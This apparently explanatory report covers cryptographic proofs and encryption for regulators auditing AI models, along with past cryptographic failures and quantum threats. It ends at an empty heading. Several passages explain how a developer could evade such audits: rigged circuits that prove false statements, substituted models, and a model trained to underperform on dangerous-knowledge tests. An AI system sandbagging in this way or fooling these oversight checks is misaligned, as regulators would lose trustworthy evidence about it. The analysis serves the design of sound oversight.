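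The drawback of the Fiat-Shamir transform is that nobody sees the prover's failed attempts. A live regulator would notice a thousand of them, but with Fiat-Shamir a developer can privately vary its first message until the hash gives a challenge that lets a false claim pass. A soundness error of 2^−40 is low enough with a live regulator, but a computer that tries a billion variants a second would succeed in about 18 minutes on average. Sable's soundness error is 2^−103, which includes the effect of a puzzle that adds computation to each attempt. A cheating developer would need around 10^31 hash computations, about a million times the number of operations in a training run at the EU threshold.

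That estimate assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function, an idealisation called a random oracle. A real hash function is a short public program, so the circuit under audit can contain a copy of it and, in effect, compute the regulator's questions in advance. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that fail for this kind of reason, but all were artificial. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) broke a standard, widely studied protocol based on GKR, a method that checks a long calculation layer by layer. For every choice of hash function, they could construct a circuit for which the protocol accepts a proof of a false statement. They also showed that any circuit can be replaced by one that computes the same function but for which they can "prove" any output they choose. Versions of the attack in which the circuit does not depend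 on the hash function are less practical or need further assumptions.

This makes step 2 of the audit critical. The developer compiles the circuit, and a regulator that checks only that the circuit computes the right function could accept one built to allow false proofs. The regulator should instead generate the circuit itself from agreed source code and reject any other version. It can also require a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute.

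Proof designers still use Fiat-Shamir. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which applied proofs to the large model DeepSeek-V3, uses it, as does Sable, whose security analysis assumes a random oracle. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier did not expect the result to lead to practical attacks, because the vulnerable circuits are still highly contrived. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, was more critical of the random-oracle idealisation, warning in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that it can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Both views are reasonable, but Schneier's reassurance is weaker for AI oversight, because the party that writes the circuit may have a reason to make it vulnerable.

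### Keeping the test secret too

A zero-knowledge audit reveals the test questions to the developer, which is a problem if they contain dangerous knowledge. In that case, the regulator needs a way to run its secret test on the developer's secret model. A TEE can do this quickly, but both sides have to trust the hardware. Two cryptographic methods don't require that trust.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three developers want to report their total computing power. Each splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to it, where sums wrap around to zero at 100. The first developer might split 20 into 71, 12 and 37, the second 35 into 5, 88 and 42, and the third 10 into 63, 9 and 38. Each developer receives one share of every figure and adds up its shares, and the three results are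 39, 9 and 17. These add up to the correct total of 65, and no developer has seen another's figure.

The parties can add shares without communicating until the end, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the overhead. Splitting numbers into shares keeps them secret as long as the parties don't pool their shares, even if no computational problem is hard. With only a regulator and a developer, however, and no third party to rely on, general-purpose protocols also need public-key cryptography.

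Fully homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate on data that it cannot read. The regulator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers. Only the regulator can decrypt them. A toy scheme with the secret key 7, in which numbers start again from zero at 1,000, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a message *m*, the regulator picks a random number *a* and a small error *e* and sends *a* together with

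*b* = 7*a* + 100*m* + *e*.

With *a* = 123 and *e* = 2, the message 3 becomes (123, 163). With *a* = 45 and *e* = −1, the message 4 becomes (45, 714). The developer adds the pairs and gets (168, 877) without knowing either message. To decrypt, the regulator subtracts 7 × 168 from 877, which gives 701 after wrapping around. The nearest hundred is 700, so the answer is 7.

The errors add up too, and multiplication makes them grow much faster. The developer has to refresh the encrypted data before the errors spoil the answer. This means running the decryption procedure on the data in encrypted form, which is slow.

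Neither method shows by itself that the developer used the right model. The developer could substitute a weaker one, and the regulator would see only plausible answers. An audit would therefore still need a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights and a proof that the calculation used them. Encryption also doesn't protect the hardware. In *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warns that someone who monitors a chip's physical signals may be able to extract a model's weights even while the chip computes on encrypted data. She says cryptographic defences against these attacks exist, but they add overhead.

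### Why homomorphic encryption is more exposed to lattice attacks

Without the small errors in the toy scheme, anyone who knew one message and its encryption could solve for the key. Real schemes use hundreds or thousands of secret numbers, and the errors turn simple equations into a hard problem about lattices. The unstructured version is slow because it needs large random matrices. A structured lattice builds each matrix from a single row, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs only 4,096 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The efficient homomorphic schemes all use this shortcut, which also gives an attacker extra structure to work with.

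Hash functions cannot replace lattices in homomorphic encryption. A good hash function destroys any relationship between its inputs, while homomorphic encryption has to preserve addition and multiplication. Any fully homomorphic scheme, even one with a single secret key, can also be used to build public-key encryption, but Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that a hash function treated as a black box is not enough to build it with a useful margin of security.

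A new attack on structured lattices would therefore leave the soundness of FlashProve and Sable intact, but it could expose the regulator's questions in every encrypted test that a developer had kept. The weights would not leak, because they never leave the developer in this arrangement. Unstructured lattices offer a slower fallback. After Anthropic published theoretical results on structured lattices in November 2026, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called for new mathematical foundations for computing on encrypted data, "at least as a backup", according to The Block.

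### What proofs cost

Proving a calculation with a general-purpose proof system takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running it, according to *Jolt Atlas* (2026). *DiFR* (November 2025) still described zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for serving language models, citing a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Systems designed for language models have since cut proving time sharply.

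| System | Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | One inference | 2,781 s | 2.7 s |
| zkLLM, as measured in 2026 | 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | 13 billion | 512 tokens, main operations only | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
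| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s of GPU time | 17 s |

These figures come mostly from the systems' own developers. Liang and colleagues estimated the time for a complete audit by measuring individual operations on synthetic data, interpolating some missing values, and adding up the results. FlashProve's time follows from its throughput of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. In an independent check, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran one prover on a model with 0.27 billion parameters and reached 89% of the reported speed.

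Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, and FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of a standard inference program. Using less precise numbers in the model does not necessarily help much. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), halving the precision of the weights in GPT-2, a small language model, reduced the proving time only from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds.

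At these speeds, a modest audit is practical. If the regulator asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each, with single-token answers, FlashProve could prove the answers in about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and the regulator would need 4.7 hours to check them one after another on a 24-thread processor. Tests in which a model works through a long task are harder to prove. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while Sable proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds.

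Proving how a developer trained a model is much further from being practical. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Even if training proofs reached FlashProve's lower overhead of 72 times, proving the 29-day run in the compute example would occupy the same 10,000 chips for 5.7 years. A developer could instead commit to every step and prove a random sample of them. Research groups are also studying proofs of how much compute training used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

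### What a valid proof leaves open

A proven score applies to the committed model, which may not be the one the public uses. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from the committed weights. The developer can still reply immediately and produce a proof only when challenged. As with sampled records, 300 random challenges have about a 95% chance of exposing a substitute model that writes 1% of the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

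A failed challenge may not indicate cheating. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can change a reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number and floating-point versions of one model agreed on the next token 86.3% of the time. A developer could serve the whole-number version to everyone and accept some loss of quality. Otherwise, the regulator has to tolerate differences, and a slightly altered model might pass too. Challenges also cover only the replies that outsiders receive, so they don't reveal whether a developer uses a different model internally.

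Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate covers only one stated objective on the chosen questions and does not guarantee safety more broadly. When the regulator wants to see a low score, for example on a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer can train a model to do badly on such questions and commit to that model, and the proof will still be valid.

Finally, the software may not do what the mathematics describes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and to write a slow reference verifier. But the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, Help Net Security reports. The fast verifier has agreed with the reference version on every test proof, which is good evidence but not a guarantee. An error in the verifier could let a false score through, and one in the prover's software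 could leak the weights. The time it takes to generate a proof could also leak them, a risk that Infobae says Anthropic left outside the scope of this version.

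## How cryptography has failed in the past

Cryptography that millions of people relied on has failed because of weak mathematics, faulty software and poorly guarded keys. The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 became insecure over many years, while the encryption scheme SIKE did so in days. In three other well-known cases, the fault was outside the main algorithm. One was in a random number generator, one in a company that issued certificates, and one in the software that created keys for identity cards.

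| Case | Who relied on it | First warning | Practical break | How it came to light | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Websites and software publishers | 1993 | Collisions in 2004, a forged certificate authority in 2008 | Researchers published both; investigators found a secret attack in 2012 | Still incomplete in 2017 |
| SHA-1 | Websites, software publishers, governments | 2005 | 2017 | Researchers published it | Due by the end of 2030 |
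| SIKE | A few trials | 2017, but only for variants | 2022 | Researchers published it | Abandoned within weeks |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Owners of firewalls and other security products | 2007 | By 2012 | Juniper reviewed its own code in 2015 | NIST dropped it in 2015; Juniper announced its removal in 2016 |
| DigiNotar | The Dutch government and Dutch companies | March 2011, at another authority | July 2011 | A browser rejected a forged certificate in August 2011 | A few weeks |
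| Estonian identity cards | About 750,000 cardholders | Early 2017, in private | 2017 | Researchers analysed public keys | About seven months |

### MD5

Ronald Rivest designed MD5, which produces 128-bit fingerprints of files, in 1991. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) dates the first warning about weaknesses in the design to 1993. Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented a collision, two files with the same fingerprint, in 2004, and by 2008 an ordinary PC could produce one in seconds. These early collisions were hard to exploit because the two files had to begin identically and the parts that differed looked like random data. In 2007 Marc Stevens removed the need for identical beginnings with the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts from two different texts and adds data to each until their fingerprints match.

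Sotirov and colleagues used this method against the certificates that identify websites. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, an ordinary one and one that made its holder a certificate authority. They then bought a commercial authority's signature on the ordinary certificate, and because the fingerprints matched, the signature was also valid on the other. Every common browser would then have accepted any certificate the researchers issued. Websites that had already moved to a better hash function were just as exposed, because a browser trusted every authority on its list equally.

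The main calculation took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, followed by up to 10 hours on a PC, and the researchers spent $657 on certificates. They also had to predict a certificate's serial number and exact time days in advance. The authority numbered its certificates in sequence and signed each one six seconds after the order, but the researchers still needed four weekends to predict both correctly. Random serial numbers would have stopped them even if the authority had kept using MD5, though the researchers called such measures "mere band-aids".

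Six certificate authorities were still signing with MD5 in 2008. About 9,000 of the 30,000 trusted certificates that the researchers collected used it, and 97% of those came from RapidSSL alone. RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates on the day of the announcement. The switch was evidently easy, but it had not happened in the four years since MD5 collisions were published.

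The researchers gave their forged certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it. In May 2012, security companies described Flame, an espionage program found mainly in the Middle East, which infected Windows computers by posing as an official update. It carried a forged Microsoft signature, which its makers had obtained through an MD5 collision because one of Microsoft's licensing services still used MD5. The forged certificate was dated February 2010, more than two years before the discovery. An analysis of the certificate showed that the collision came from an unpublished chosen-prefix method, so Flame's makers, who by most accounts worked for a state, had done their own research on MD5.

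### SHA-1

Many authorities replaced MD5 with SHA-1, which produces 160-bit fingerprints and had been a US standard since 1995. Sotirov and colleagues listed SHA-1 as an acceptable substitute but advised against adopting it in new products because it was already weakening. Finding a collision in a sound 160-bit hash function should take about 2^80 computations.

| Year | Progress against SHA-1 | Cost in SHA-1 computations |
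|---|---|---|
| 2005 | First attack on the full function, on paper | 2^69 |
| 2013 | Improved attack, on paper | 2^61 |
| 2017 | First collision, as two PDF files with different contents | 2^63 |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 |

The 2017 computation took more computing than the 2013 estimate because graphics processors were less efficient than the theory assumed, and time was also lost spreading the work over several data centres. It used about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time. Three years later, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision, which is more dangerous, using 900 rented gaming cards for two months. They paid $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000, or $11,000 for a simple collision.

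"SHA-1 is a Shambles" (2020) shows what an attacker could do with a SHA-1 collision, using two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email. One key carried the attacker's name and picture and the other carried the victim's name, but the parts that other people sign had the same SHA-1 hash. Anyone who signed the attacker's key to vouch for it would unknowingly have vouched for the false key in the victim's name too.

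A large AI developer could have carried out this attack much more easily than the academics. Leurent and Peyrin estimated that it would take 107 years on a single gaming card, a 2016 model. If the 10,000 chips in the compute example computed SHA-1 no faster than that card, they would finish in about four days.

NIST had given users plenty of notice, as its record of policy statements on hash functions shows (NIST, 2022). In March 2006, it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and timestamps as soon as practical, and to use its successor, SHA-2, after 2010. In September 2012 and again in August 2015, it was still telling them that they "should stop". In December 2022, NIST announced that it would remove SHA-1 from its last remaining protocols by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

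That figure overstates how long signatures were in danger. Leurent and Peyrin report that NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures from the end of 2013, and many of the uses it still allowed, such as deriving one key from another, do not depend on collisions being hard to find. NIST also expects people to need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle material they protected earlier.

Leurent and Peyrin blame the slow replacement of SHA-1 on the cost of changing systems, the decade without an actual collision and the difficulty of exploiting a simple collision. Estimates of an attack's price seem to have had more effect than estimates of the computation it required. In 2012 Bruce Schneier expected a collision to cost about $700,000 by 2015. When researchers lowered the estimate to between $75,000 and $120,000 in 2015, the industry body that sets rules for website certificates almost immediately dropped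 a proposal to keep issuing them with SHA-1.

Even after most people had stopped using SHA-1, software that still accepted it remained a danger. Leurent and Peyrin warn that an attacker who sits between two computers can make them fall back on SHA-1 if both still support it. Retiring a hash function therefore requires removing support for it from the regulator's own software as well as from the developers' chips.

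### SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding an isogeny, a special kind of map, between two given elliptic curves. The idea dates from 2011. A team that included researchers from several companies submitted SIKE to NIST's competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2017. Its keys were much smaller than those of most rivals.

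In July 2022 NIST chose SIKE as one of four candidates for a further round of study. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it a few weeks later (Bernstein 2023, *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*). They needed about ten minutes on one processor core to recover the secret key of the smallest version then offered, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128. Follow-up work broke a much larger version in 11 seconds, so longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

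For two parties to reach the same key, each had to publish how its secret map moved certain points on the curve. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to show that this extra information revealed the secret map. There had been a hint of this in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the same extra points to attack variants of the scheme with unusual parameters, but his method did not work on SIKE itself. Estimates of the computation needed to break SIKE never fell gradually as they did for SHA-1, so nobody tracking them would have expected the break.

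Very little depended on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare tested it on real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional elliptic-curve method that the attack does not affect.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper's firewalls

Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable, so every system that creates them needs a source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that uses two fixed points *P* and *Q* on an elliptic curve. At each step it derives a number *r* from its secret state, outputs most of the first coordinate of *rQ*, and takes its next state from *rP*.

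Suppose someone knows the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*,

so that person can calculate the next internal state from one block of output, after guessing the few missing digits, and from it every later "random" number. Everyone else would have to find *d* by solving a discrete logarithm problem. The secret exponent in a Pedersen commitment gives its owner a similar advantage.

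The standard did not explain where *Q* came from. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could know *d*, but they did not claim that anyone did. The generator was slow, and cryptographers had already found flaws in its output, but it stayed in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. NIST advised against the generator that month and removed it from the final revised standard in 2015.

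Juniper Networks had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its ScreenOS firewalls since 2008, with its own *Q*. The company said that a second generator processed the output, which would have made knowing *d* useless, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's source code replaced the company's *Q* with another, and Juniper shipped the altered software to customers. From then on, anyone who knew the *d* for the new *Q* could decrypt the private connections the firewalls protected just by eavesdropping on them.

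Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015, about three years after the first altered release. It published corrected software at once and said the following month that it would remove the generator. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway later reconstructed what had happened by comparing versions of the software.

Attestation would not have revealed this attack, because every firewall was running exactly the software Juniper had released. Testing the firewalls' behavior would probably have missed it too, since the generator works equally well whether *Q* was chosen honestly or maliciously. A regulator that approves firmware for AI chips would have to ask who chose each constant in the code and how they can prove it.

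### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for companies and within the Dutch government's own system. The industry had received a warning in March 2011, when an intruder obtained nine false certificates through a partner of another authority, Comodo. In June an intruder entered DigiNotar's network, and on 10 July its systems signed a certificate for Google's websites that Google had never requested.

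DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found but missed the one for Google, and it told neither the public nor the browser makers. In late August, a user in Iran reported on a Google help forum that his Chrome browser would not open Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

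The security firm Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the one for Google, which someone had evidently used to intercept email on a large scale. Fox-IT could not be certain that the list was complete because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records. DigiNotar's status server had been answering "good" for any certificate that nobody had revoked, including ones missing from its records. The investigators had it changed to recognise only certificates that DigiNotar knew it had issued.

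The Dutch government at first still trusted the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for its services. On 3 September, after Fox-IT could not rule out that the intruder had also reached the systems that issued them, the government withdrew its trust and took over the company's operations. It could not disable all the certificates that night because government offices and businesses used them to exchange data automatically. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed the Dutch release of the update that would have blocked DigiNotar, which gave administrators about a week to install certificates from other suppliers. In the meantime, they knowingly relied on suspect certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

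The thief had access to machines that signed whatever he asked for, so he did not have to break any mathematics. The incident gave Google's engineers a strong reason to develop the public certificate logs that Laurie and colleagues specified, in which domain owners can look for certificates they did not request.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use a state identity card to sign contracts, collect prescriptions and vote online. Each card contains a chip that creates RSA keys and keeps the private ones inside. An RSA public key includes the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes. Infineon, the chip's maker, had sped up the search for primes by considering only numbers with a particular structure. Its key-generation software had passed official security certification.

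Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, working with partners in Britain and Italy, discovered the structure by studying large numbers of public keys. An attacker could recognise an affected public key at once and needed nothing else to work out the private key. The researchers estimated that recovering a 2,048-bit private key, the size on the Estonian cards, would cost between $20,000 and $40,000 in rented computing. Attacking all 750,000 cards would have cost at least $15 billion, but an attacker who wanted to impersonate a minister would have needed to break only that minister's card.

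The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017. Estonia's authorities learned of it on 30 August and informed the public on 5 September, six weeks before the researchers announced it. The government closed its public directory of keys to make attacks harder, since an attacker needs the victim's public key. It went ahead with local elections in October, in which almost a third of voters cast their ballots online.

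Engineers prepared a fix that did not require replacing the cards. The chips could also create elliptic-curve keys, which the faulty code did not affect, so cardholders could get new keys and certificates online or at a service point. The authorities suspended the old certificates at midnight on 3 November, after the researchers had published their method. Updates were available until the end of March 2018, with priority for doctors and officials who needed their cards for work. People could also log in with a mobile-phone identity that used different chips. The authorities found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

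Estonia continued to recognise signatures made before the suspension, whereas Nikon had invalidated all the signatures its camera had put on photographs. Estonia could keep accepting the earlier signatures because attacking each card was expensive and nobody was known to have done it before the flaw became public.

### How often new algorithms fail

NIST's post-quantum competition gives a better measure of how often new algorithms fail than famous failures do, because it provides a complete list of candidates from a single date. Bernstein found that by November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of the 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017. These included 12 of the 48 that were still unbroken after the first round of public review, which lasted about a year, and 10 of the 28 that NIST selected for its second round.

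Those counts depend heavily on what "broken" means. NIST required every candidate to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimated would take 2^143 elementary logic operations. Bernstein calls a candidate broken if a published attack on the smallest version its designers submitted clearly takes less computation than that. EMBLEM is broken by this definition, although the attack reduces the computation only by a factor of about 128 and is still far from feasible. Rainbow is also broken, by an attack that takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop. His list includes the estimated computation for each attack, so readers can recount with stricter definitions.

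| Group of candidates | Attack demonstrated or nearly instant | Estimated cost of 2^80 or less | Easier than AES-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 submissions | 20 (29%) | 28 (41%) | 33 (48%) |
| 48 unbroken after the first round | 6 (13%) | 9 (19%) | 12 (25%) |
| 28 that NIST selected for the second round | 4 (14%) | 7 (25%) | 10 (36%) |

Even by the strictest count, practical attacks later broke about one in seven of the candidates that NIST selected after a year of public attempts to break them.

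Bernstein's definition is lenient in other respects. It counts a candidate as unbroken whenever the amount of computation an attack needs is uncertain, as it is for many lattice-based schemes. It also ignores software errors, so RSA would count as unbroken in Estonia, although the keys on 750,000 cards were weak.

Bernstein also notes that the candidates NIST selected were broken more often than those it passed over, of which 2 in 20 had been broken. He calculates that chance alone would produce such a pattern less than 1% of the time, and suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security. But he acknowledges that the calculation treats each failure as independent, when one line of attack broke four related candidates. If the submissions that NIST later merged count as one, 7 of the 24 selected candidates were broken, against 2 of the 20 others, and a standard test gives about a 12%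 chance of a gap at least that large by luck. Bernstein also considers that researchers may have spent more time attacking the candidates NIST had selected. He helped design several surviving candidates and has gone to court for documents about the selection, so he has a stake in the matter. However, his attack data are public, and the high overall failure rate does not depend on his criticism of NIST.

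These figures describe new proposals, many from small teams, and a standard that has survived longer scrutiny should be less likely to break. They are most relevant to oversight schemes that would adopt new cryptography. If a proof system or signature scheme is a year or two old, a regulator would be unwise to put the chance of a break (*b* in the earlier formula) below several percent.

### Algorithms that have held

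AES has been in use since 2001, and no practical attack on the full cipher has appeared. A 2011 attack on full AES-128 takes about 2^126 operations, which is still about a quarter as many as trying every key. SHA-2 dates from the same period and also has no known practical break. In 2015 NIST saw no need to move from it to the newer SHA-3. RSA has withstood attacks by ordinary computers since 1977, but only because its users chose longer keys as factoring methods improved. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number, and 2,048 bits is now a common minimum key length.

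A long record without a break is weaker evidence of security than it appears. If AES had faced a 3% chance of being broken each year, it would have had nearly an even chance of surviving 25 years. With an 11% annual chance, it would have had about a one in twenty chance. A regulator that knew only that AES had gone unbroken for 25 years could not conclude that the yearly risk was negligible.

Ciphers and hash functions scramble data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Their attacks on SHA-1 eventually reached the full function, and later ones needed less computation. Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto* reviews two decades of attacks on four widely used designs, AES, SHA-3, ChaCha and BLAKE2, and argues that all four would be no less safe with significantly fewer rounds. Aumasson proposes removing rounds to save time, but for AI oversight the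 same evidence is a reason to keep them, because the spare rounds provide a margin against better attacks, and checking a report or a log takes so little computation that the time saved would hardly matter.

This history relies on published research, and people who can exploit a break have good reason not to publish it. In the 1970s, the IBM team that designed DES, the predecessor of AES, knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and kept the method secret at the government's request. Academic researchers rediscovered it only around 1990. Flame's unpublished collision method became known because the malware was discovered, and a similar method used sparingly might still be secret. The number of known failures is therefore a minimum, and some algorithms with no known break may already have been broken.

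### Warning time, silent use and recovery

The first MD5 collision came 11 years after the first criticism of its design, and the first SHA-1 collision came 12 years after the first theoretical attack. A regulator could have used those years to renew its archives and change its rules. But the collision dates reflect academic budgets. The 2005 attack on SHA-1 needed 2^69 computations, which 10,000 chips as fast as the 2016 gaming card could do in about six months. If the inspected party owns a large data centre, the regulator should start replacing a hash function when someone publishes a credible theoretical attack.

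Monitoring published attacks would not have helped with SIKE, or with DigiNotar, where the first forged signature came before anyone outside the company knew of the intrusion. In Estonia, the warning came from researchers who told the manufacturer first and delayed publication, which an attacker who found the flaw would not have done.

Attackers exploited three of the failures in secret: MD5 for at least two years if the date on Flame's certificate is right, Dual_EC_DRBG for about three, and DigiNotar for seven weeks. The forged signatures on Flame and on the false Google certificate passed the usual checks. Juniper's engineers found the altered constant by rereading code, and investigators found Flame through the infected computers. The DigiNotar attack ended soonest because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's sites, which DigiNotar could not change. An AI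 regulator could gain a similar advantage by keeping its own list of the chips a manufacturer had sold, since a valid report from a chip not on the list would expose a forged certificate.

How quickly people recovered depended on their records as much as on their technology. Estonia knew which cards had weak keys, could reach their owners and had a second algorithm already on the chip, so it replaced the keys without withdrawing the cards. DigiNotar could not say with certainty which certificates the intruder had signed, so the Dutch government had to give up genuine certificates along with the false ones. If a thief signed certificates with a chip maker's key, the maker would have the same problem unless it had recorded every genuine certificate somewhere the thief could not alter.

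## Quantum computers and attacks found by AI

People devised the attacks that broke MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE, and ran them on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures outright, but nobody has built one. In 2026, AI models began to find mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The published AI-found attacks threaten no system in use, but they come from the companies that AI oversight is meant to check.

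### How Shor's algorithm works

An ordinary computer stores bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and *n* qubits can hold a combination of 2^*n* values. A quantum computer can apply a function to all those values together, but reading the output gives the result for only one of them, chosen at random, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains. A useful quantum algorithm must therefore combine the results before they are read, so that the output reveals something about all of them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this that reveals a function's period, the interval after which its values repeat.

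Anyone who can find periods can factor numbers. To factor 15, take the powers of 2 and keep the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4 and so on, with a period of four. This means that 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and

2⁴ − 1 = (2² − 1)(2² + 1) = 3 × 5.

For a larger number *N*, the computer picks a base *a* and finds the period *r* of its powers modulo *N*. If *r* is even, *a*^*r* − 1 splits into two brackets in the same way. Each bracket usually shares a factor with *N*, which an ordinary computer can extract quickly. If it doesn't, another base will soon work. Only finding *r* requires a quantum computer, because *r* can be hundreds of digits long for an RSA key.

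Elliptic-curve keys fail for a similar reason. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed public point. Consider the function

*f*(*x*, *y*) = *xG* + *yQ* = (*x* + *ky*)*G*.

The function's value stays the same if *x* rises by *k* while *y* falls by 1, so the private key *k* is part of its period. The same method finds the secret exponents behind Pedersen commitments and the setup files of pairing-based proofs.

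Longer keys offer little protection against quantum computers. With ordinary multiplication methods, Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as much work to break an RSA key that is twice as long. Elliptic-curve keys are probably easier targets, because they are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally hard for conventional computers to break.

### Why hash functions and symmetric ciphers are safer

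Shor's algorithm exploits a repeating pattern, and designers of hash functions and symmetric ciphers try to avoid creating such patterns. Without a pattern to exploit, an attacker has to use Grover's algorithm, a general quantum search method from 1996 that finds the right answer among *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. Searching for an AES-128 key this way would take roughly 2^64 steps instead of 2^128.

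A quantum search for a 128-bit key takes about 2^64 steps, which have to run one after another. At a million steps a second, the search would take more than 400,000 years. Extra machines help little, because 10,000 of them would be only 100 times as fast as one. Switching to 256-bit keys raises the number of steps to about 2^128, the same as for a classical search for a 128-bit key. A quantum algorithm for finding collisions in a 256-bit hash function needs about 2^85 steps in theory, but it also needs a quantum-readable memory with about as many entries.

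In the compute example, a quantum computer would therefore leave the log and the stored fingerprints intact. But if the chips use elliptic curves, as today's usually do, someone with a quantum computer could forge the chips' reports and the manufacturer's certificates.

### How large the machine would have to be

Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer would need many physical qubits to act as one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå, a Swedish government cryptographer, estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could do it in less than a week, under the same hardware assumptions.

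Multiplying qubits by hours gives about 160 million qubit-hours for the first design and at most 168 million for the second, so Gidney mainly made the machine smaller and slower. That matters because size is the main obstacle to building one. Better methods alone cut the estimated number of qubits by a factor of twenty in six years. In 2023 the computer scientist Oded Regev found the first way to make the number of quantum operations grow more slowly with the size of the number being factored, though Ekerå cautioned that it would need more work to beat existing methods in practice.

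Expectations in December 2026 still differed widely. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* reported that some experts saw a significant chance of such machines between 2029 and 2031, while Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* described practical quantum computers as years or even decades away. Factoring records will give little warning. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. The company, which carries a large share of internet traffic, adds that even by conservative estimates, quantum computers will break RSA-2048 less than three years after they overtake ordinary computers at factoring.

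### Recorded messages and forged signatures

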